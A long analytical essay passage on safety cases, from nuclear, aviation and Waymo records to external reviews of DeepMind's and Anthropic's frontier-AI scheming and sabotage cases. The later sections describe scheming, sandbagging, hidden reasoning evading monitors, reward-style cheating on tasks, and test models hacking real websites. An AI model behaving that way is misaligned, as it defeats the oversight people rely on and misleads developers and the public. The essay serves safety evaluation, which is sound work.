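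New pumps still fail. The FDA cleared Baxter's Novum IQ large-volume pump in 2024, almost ten years after the final guidance. In 2025 Baxter had to warn hospitals that the pump could deliver too little of a drug, after reports of serious injuries and deaths. One pump's record isn't enough to show whether assurance cases help. To find out, researchers would need to know how many pumps of each type are in use, and the FDA's reporting system doesn't collect that number.

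### Core melts, calculated and observed

Reactor safety cases include a core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. Analysts calculate it using fault trees and similar diagrams. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. Westinghouse calculated about one in two million for its AP1000, a newer design.

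The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, fuel melted on a large scale in three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, or roughly one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the rate for melted cores is roughly one per 4,000 reactor-years.

If the true worldwide average were the regulator's benchmark of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be 32%. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark. If the average were ten times better, at one in 100,000, we would expect 0.2 accidents, and the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 900, so the record is very hard to reconcile with that rate.

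In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2016, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting gave a more pessimistic estimate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one might occur in the next decade. They also found little or no sign that the industry had learned from earlier accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. The decade has passed without a core melt, but this is only weak evidence against their estimate, because even at that rate there was about a 30% chance of no core melts worldwide in ten years.

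Nuclear plants differ and have improved, so estimates that average over old and new designs may well overstate the risk of newer plants. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building, and its power could surge as its cooling water boiled away. Operators elsewhere improved their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and many added portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. But leaving out reactors of Chernobyl's type lowers the observed accident rate by only about a third, because they account for one of the three accidents and a small share of operating years. Three accidents are also too few to show how much the later changes helped.

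The calculated figures may not cover the same accidents as the operating record either. Some calculations included only faults that begin inside the plant. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the emergency generators. Such an accident doesn't refute a calculation that left out tsunamis, but that calculation can't support a claim about the plant's total risk.

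In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), the sociologist John Downer asked why reactor safety calculations kept their credibility after the disaster. Commentators had argued that the Japanese plant was unlike others, that its owner had neglected the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the problem. Any of these may be true, but Downer distrusts such defences when people use them after every accident, because then no accident could ever count against the method. Defenders could meet the objection by saying in advance which plants they would accept as a fair test.

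Downer and Ramana (2021), in *Empires built on sand*, took the argument further with a case study of the contested American approval of the AP1000. They concluded that reactor safety assessments rest on different foundations from most engineering knowledge. Bridge designers' methods have been tested on thousands of bridges that stood or fell, but nobody can check an accident rate of one in two million reactor-years that way. By late 2026, the first six AP1000s had run for a combined 38 reactor-years or so without an accident, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 13 reactor-years.

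Confidence in the figure therefore depends almost entirely on whether the analysts missed anything. This doesn't show that the AP1000 is dangerous. Its emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation, which is a sound engineering reason to expect fewer failures than in plants that need pumps.

### The airliner record

Airliners have a far better safety record with a similar kind of paperwork. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. The average over the previous five years was five fatal accidents a year.

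This record compares well with the target behind the one-in-a-billion limit. The officials who certified Concorde allowed one severe accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If flights average two hours, that would permit about eight accidents a year at present traffic from system failures alone, whereas airlines had seven from all causes. Certification, maintenance, training and air traffic control together are therefore achieving a lower accident rate than those officials allowed, whatever the faults in individual assessments.

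Downer accepts this record but doubts that the calculations produced it. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that no test or model could establish such low failure rates before an aircraft flies. He says manufacturers achieved them by making slow changes to a stable basic design and learning from decades of accidents. On this view, engineers can trust the assessment of a new airliner mainly because the aircraft closely resembles older ones whose weaknesses they already know.

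Airliners have far more operating experience than reactors. All the power reactors in history have operated for a total of some 175 million hours, and airliners fly more than that in little more than two years. Reactors also differ more from one another than airliners do, so a lesson from one may not apply to another.

Radical designs provide some support for Downer. Concorde crashed once in roughly 90,000 flights, a rate of 11 per million, although a single accident gives only a loose estimate. The Airbus A320 brought computerised flight controls to ordinary airliners in 1988 and had three fatal crashes in its first four years. The 787's battery, which failed far more often than Boeing had predicted, was also new to large airliners. The 737 MAX fits the pattern less neatly, because it had two fatal crashes in its first 650,000 or so flights even though the FAA had approved it as an update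 of one of the most familiar aircraft in the world. Trust based on its familiar parts was wrongly extended to its new software.

Other evidence fits his account less well. According to Airbus's accident statistics, each generation of jets has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before, and the A320's descendants belong to the safest generation. A large innovation can evidently improve safety once manufacturers and airlines have worked through its early problems. The calculations probably contribute too, because engineers have to look for single failures to do them and can use the results to see where a backup is worth its weight. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of experience, because aviation has never had one without the other for long.

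### How Waymo argues that its cars are safe

Driverless cars are a much newer technology, but Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has quickly built up a record by running taxis without a person at the wheel in several American cities. The cars rely heavily on machine learning to recognise other road users and predict what they will do, and no other AI system that acts in the physical world has a larger public safety record.

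*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's method. The main claim is that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Waymo (2023) divides the hazards covered by that claim into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its equipment, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, and in-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service.

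For behavioural hazards, the engineers then have to decide what would count as good enough. Favarò and colleagues use five dimensions to check that the criteria leave no obvious gap:

- how severe the possible injuries are
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to someone else's mistake
- which driving skill is involved
- whether the system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to totals

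A driverless car with a low average crash rate meets a criterion based on totals, but it would still be unacceptable if it repeatedly failed at one manoeuvre.

Waymo repeats the assessment for each new configuration of hardware or software. Waymo (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria that a release must meet, and notes that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a vehicle is ready. The safety case provides a separate check on whether this approval process is suitable. Waymo has published the method but not a complete case with the targets and results for a particular release. Outsiders therefore can't compare predicted and actual rates, as investigators could for the 787's battery.

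### 271 million miles

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compared its crashes on ordinary streets with police data for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
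|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 180, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58. Chance can affect a count that small, but even at the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval, the reduction would be about 85%.

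Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report a crash, so the analysts raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that correction, the human rate falls to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The analysts also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most, but they couldn't adjust for time of day. Because the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, it is suitable for judging whether Waymo's arrival made the streets safer, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car.

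The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its total.

Waymo prepared this analysis itself, but it publishes the mileage and the identifier of every crash, so others can match them against the federal database. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS judged which of the reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have called the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and a higher rate only in Austin. The study ended in 2024, before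 Waymo opened its public service in Austin, so the sample there was small. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in the city.

The company and an outside group both found an overall reduction despite using different definitions, so the reduction is hard to dismiss. Their agreement is far stronger evidence than a test programme could have provided before launch.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo has now covered almost that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding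 driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. Each fatal crash raises the mileage needed, even if the Waymo was stationary.

The company partly fills the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash if the simulated road users behave realistically, but it can't cover a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

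### Closed freeway lanes

The 82% figure also excludes freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, and California banned it from freeways a year later.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, one of the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding another hazard.

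Waymo stopped freeway driving again and wrote new software to recognise such zones better and slow down near them. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Drawing on the later recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

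The last three occurred on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The state's ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall, over cars that didn't respond properly to police directing traffic, followed a collision. Waymo had already updated the software for that recall.

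Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, so they don't appear in any injury statistic. Waymo could therefore truthfully say that its technology reduces injuries, even though construction workers faced an imminent hazard, as the regulator said. I would put more weight on the regulator's evidence for its decision, because a car moving at speed among people on foot can kill several of them. The eleven incidents after a completed repair are also direct evidence that the repair was inadequate.

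Five cars made the same mistake on one day in Phoenix, and seven did in the Bay Area. When a whole fleet runs one program, a flaw in that program can affect every car that meets the same conditions. Human drivers make more mistakes in total, but they rarely all misread the same cones. A fleet's miles are therefore less independent than they look, and ten million miles on open roads provide almost no evidence of how the cars handle closed roads.

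Waymo reacted faster to its first cluster of events than Boeing did to the MD-11's broken bearing races. It soon restricted freeway driving and had a recall under way within two months. Its monitoring worked well for finding the problem, but the judgement in June that the problem had gone was weak.

Other new conditions have also caused problems for the company. In April 2026 an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, which led to the recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports analysts' broader caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the five cities in the crash analysis gets much snow.

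### A fault that arrived with an update

A driverless car's past miles are weaker evidence of its safety once its software changes. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children might be crossing.

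NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the older feature caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. Similarly, an unchanged sensor on the 737 MAX became dangerous when new software began to use it. The first known case involving a Waymo car occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

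The violations continued after the correction. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. According to Claims Journal, federal investigators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations they were examining came after it.

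The millions of miles that Waymo drove before August 2025 could not have revealed a fault that did not yet exist. The company pools the miles from all its releases because smaller samples would have less statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on road safety, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the next release needs to know how much of the record applies to it.

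Some of the operating evidence can be rebuilt quickly after a new release. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the release would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than people. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so its fleet could cover that distance within weeks, but the public would be exposed to the new release during that time. For safety around school buses, the useful measure is the number of encounters with a stopped bus, which total mileage does not show.

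### What Cruise disclosed

Any operating record depends on the operator reporting honestly. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision as a side impact and followed its rule for such cases by pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

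Pulling over is a sensible design control after most minor collisions, but it made this one much worse because the car had not detected that someone was underneath. Days earlier, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. No one could have predicted such an event from that figure.

Cruise's early public account described the first impact and left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles and had not shown officials the later part of the video. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by the company found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show officials what happened and had not pointed out the dragging themselves, and that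 poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that executives had set out to deceive.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the following month.

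Waymo's recall filings, by comparison, include dates and numbers for events in which nobody was hurt, and its crash data can be matched with federal reports. But companies also supply the data in the federal database. The Cruise report was false about the most important fact of the crash, and regulators learned the truth because they eventually saw the complete video.

### Standards that require a safety case

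UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products. Philip Koopman, the expert witness in the Toyota case, led its drafting. It requires an independent assessment and a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence. It also includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the writers of the safety case must consider. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test.

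Its most useful feature for a fleet in service is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim in the case. If the claim is that cars recognise closed lanes, the company might count how many times cars enter them per thousand encounters and set a limit. Exceeding the limit would show that the claim was false, even if nobody had been hurt, and the company would have to correct the car or the argument. With such an indicator, the Nimrod's frequent fuel leaks would have counted against its safety case.

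The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and use a safety case to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said it relies more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

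The forum adopted a parallel text for countries outside the first treaty, including the United States. The text's requirements, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), include validation by simulation, on test tracks and on real roads; a documented safety case covering the whole driving task; and reporting after deployment.

The first regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Approval authorities will then have to judge safety cases for software that manufacturers may change several times a year.

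## Frontier AI safety cases that outsiders have reviewed

Authorities that approve driverless cars can compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are trying to rule out catastrophes that have no accident record. One danger they worry about is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind has published a safety case on scheming for one model, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of reports on it. Outsiders have reviewed both companies' arguments in detail.

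### DeepMind's two-part argument

In a safety case published in May 2025, DeepMind concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) divide the argument into two branches in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

In the first branch, DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is, where it is running and how people supervise it. DeepMind based this claim on published research and its own threat analysis.

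The second branch is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such stealth or lacked enough situational awareness. The evidence was the model's poor performance on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity.

If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is much harder.

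According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind listed several defeaters, including doubts about human oversight, and recognised that a model might get around that oversight. It also acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much situational awareness a dangerous model would need. It considered these doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They still found the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests.

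### What the published case left open

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, helped devise. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the paper's main text doesn't report whether DeepMind replied.

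Their first objections were about what the case covered.

| What a reviewer needs to know | What the published case left open |
|---|---|
| Which decision does the case support? | Whether DeepMind used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or wrote it only as research |
| How much harm is "severe"? | Any threshold in deaths, injuries or money |
| Which causes of harm count? | Whether it covers honest mistakes, or people misusing a model that is also scheming |
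| What is the system? | Whether it is the language model alone or includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards |
| Where will it run? | Whether "internal deployment" means some DeepMind teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| When does the case expire? | What behaviour by the model would make it invalid |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not determine the model's setting, which probably matters more. A model that helps a few researchers has far fewer opportunities to do damage than one that can change the code of Android, Chrome or Google Search, so it is hard to judge whether DeepMind's case is adequate without knowing which setting applies.

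DeepMind also published no full hazard analysis, no estimate of the risks and no safety requirements derived from them, though such documents may exist inside the company. The reviewers therefore brainstormed their own routes to severe harm and worked out four in detail. Some began with a model weakening DeepMind's safeguards, and a later model could then exploit the weakness. A model could weaken the safeguards without scheming if staff relied too much on AI and let their own checks lapse.

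The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, the missing hazard analysis is a minor fault, but then nobody should cite the paper as sufficient grounds for deploying the model.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind based its claim about stealth on the argument that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled this support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

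They then looked for counter-examples and described two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change with privileged access got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to be stealthy.

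Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike incident meets their definition. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. A defender of the case could reply that a scheming model would have to find a change that would do great damage and then get it approved without revealing its purpose.

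But the incidents suggest that getting approval may require little skill. If a disastrous change can pass review when nobody is hiding anything, a deliberate one could pass as an honest mistake. DeepMind may then have tested for more stealth than a model needs to cause severe harm, so even if the second branch is correct and a model falls short of the best human deceivers, it could still be dangerous.

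The claim that "basic" situational awareness is the minimum a model needs to cause severe harm had similarly weak support. DeepMind called it expert consensus and cited two sources. The reviewers thought these sources showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that the basic level is the minimum.

### Moderate and weak support

The two reviewers used the reasoning behind confirmation measures to weigh the test results. They gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise useful for examining the evidence, but did not find the ratings useful.

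They broke the question into three parts: whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model clearly performed badly on them, and whether bad performance meant the model would also lack the ability in deployment.

The test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. Claims about deployment also require an argument that deployment resembles the tests. GS Yuasa's nail test on the 787's battery had the same weakness as evidence about the battery in service.

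The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In the first, they argue that the tests can't establish inability. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. A model might also do better in deployment, where it could have tools and information from earlier work.

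The second counter-case challenges the comparison between AI systems and employees. AI works faster than people and can produce more than they can realistically check. Many copies of a model can make the same error at once, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes. Human supervisors also tire of alerts and tend to trust machines too readily.

The third argues that testing the finished product is never enough when a failure could be severe. The developer would also need evidence about how it built the model and how well it manages safety.

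None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports work much like safety cases. Each breaks a conclusion about risk into smaller claims and gives evidence for them. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed three of these arguments. It received confidential material, and Anthropic revised its text, or was expected to, in response to METR's comments.

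METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing METR's view of the overall conclusion. A "critical" issue would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR has not used this rating for Anthropic.

| METR's review | Argument reviewed | METR's view of the conclusion | Change after Anthropic's actual or expected revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed, and found the evidence adequate overall | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 |
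| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |

The first argument came from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They examined nine routes to such harm, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and made three general claims about Opus 4:

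- It was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the conclusion and the first claim, and mostly agrees with the other two. Its main doubt is about the second. A model writes out much of its reasoning before it acts, and people can check that text for signs of trouble, but METR thought a model might not need to write anything down to make a simple decision, such as whether to behave well because it seemed to be in a test.

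How seriously to take this possibility depended partly on how Anthropic trained the model. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Checking the report's logic would not have revealed this error, because the argument was sound if the original answer was true.

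### Agreement for reasons outside the report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic had said it would publish the report shortly after the model's launch, so METR's review could not inform the decision to release the model. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026 and sent comments two weeks later. Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March.

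METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but makes major objections. Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, so its good behaviour in them was weak evidence about its goals. METR also knew of clear misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long software tasks, for instance, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

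The second objection is that the report gave very little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's revision addressed two significant issues that METR had raised in February. The draft had relied too heavily on the assumption that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. It had also not described the abilities needed for sabotage in a way that a test could contradict. After the revision, METR still wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

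Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment testing how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made the model seem slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR (2026) said in its summary that it was more confident in the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

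### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's next review focused mainly on Anthropic's employee survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic instead relied mainly on asking employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

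Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Three had initially answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible, but Anthropic contacted those five and then counted them all as negative. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds further problems with the survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every employee had thought the chance was 40%, all of them would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would still have had no grounds for calling the risk very low. According to the survey's title and introduction, its purpose was to help rule the danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed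 up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no evidence that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but had seen only summaries of those exchanges.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation of research would not rule out its dangers, because AI that carried out all the experiments might speed up progress enough to create them even if humans still chose the direction of research.

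METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have requested much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical. A reader who looks only at METR's ratings could easily miss that they depended on evidence from outside the report.

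Months of public use are fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, because many people had reason to try and success would have been hard to hide. They are much weaker evidence that the model never sabotages anything, since successful sabotage might go unnoticed. This evidence is also available only after release, so it can't support the decision to release a model.

METR wrote an updated review assuming Anthropic would state that one employee had not answered directly. This correction makes the report more accurate but does not make the weak survey any stronger.

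### Later models, less review

METR's May review excludes Claude Mythos Preview, the much stronger model that followed Opus 4.6. In its risk report on that model, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers, but METR does not appear to have published a review of it. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that METR did test an early version and estimated that it would succeed half the time at tasks of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's argument for Opus 4 had relied partly on that model being unreliable after tens of minutes.

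Anthropic's next full Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so. He also doubted the argument that the company's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, pointing out that Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 cases in which models under test had unintended access to the internet, including three in which they hacked real websites. A later search, prompted by events at OpenAI, found these cases.

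The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not been running on contractor chats. They were off for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As with the Nimrod's missing fire suppression, a reviewer who read only the description of the filters would have had no reason to suspect this. A test request sent through the contractors' system would have been better evidence than any description.

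*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) used public evidence to assess Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The outside reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold, but objected that the finding depended on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of the finding, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks. They cited a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example of what an outside assessor could do with non-public data.

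### The engineers' critique and the case for testing

Feakins and colleagues at York make the broader criticism that AI researchers' safety cases tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it when it was ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. A safety case for a model should likewise explain how developers chose the training data and methods, what they did about each hazard, and who accepted the risk that remained.

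Feakins and colleagues also object to defining the hazard by the size of the catastrophe. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues considers harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals is hazardous only once it can do that much damage. An engineer would normally record the hazard earlier and track it as the system grew more powerful.

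Feakins and colleagues add that AI developers who use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method can't cite its record in other industries as justification. The objection is fair, though there is little evidence of how well the method has worked in those industries.

Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about testing. Their paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* argues that engineers need to understand a critical component almost completely, and that they can't do this for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers do understand. This works best when the simpler system can recognise danger, as when a speed limiter overrides a car's driving software. It is harder to apply to a model that does research, because no simple device can recognise a subtly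 misleading experiment. Bloomfield also co-wrote the DeepMind review, which cites his work with Rushby on this point, so the review doesn't independently support their view.

AI researchers have good reasons for relying on tests. Nobody can yet write a complete specification for a general-purpose model or inspect its internals well enough to be sure of its aims, so its behaviour is the most direct evidence available. Showing that a weak model can't do something is also easier than showing that a capable one won't. If a model often fails at tasks much simpler than sabotage, developers have a wide safety margin even if their tests are crude. Outsiders can also repeat published tests, which they can't do with a company's account of its own diligence.

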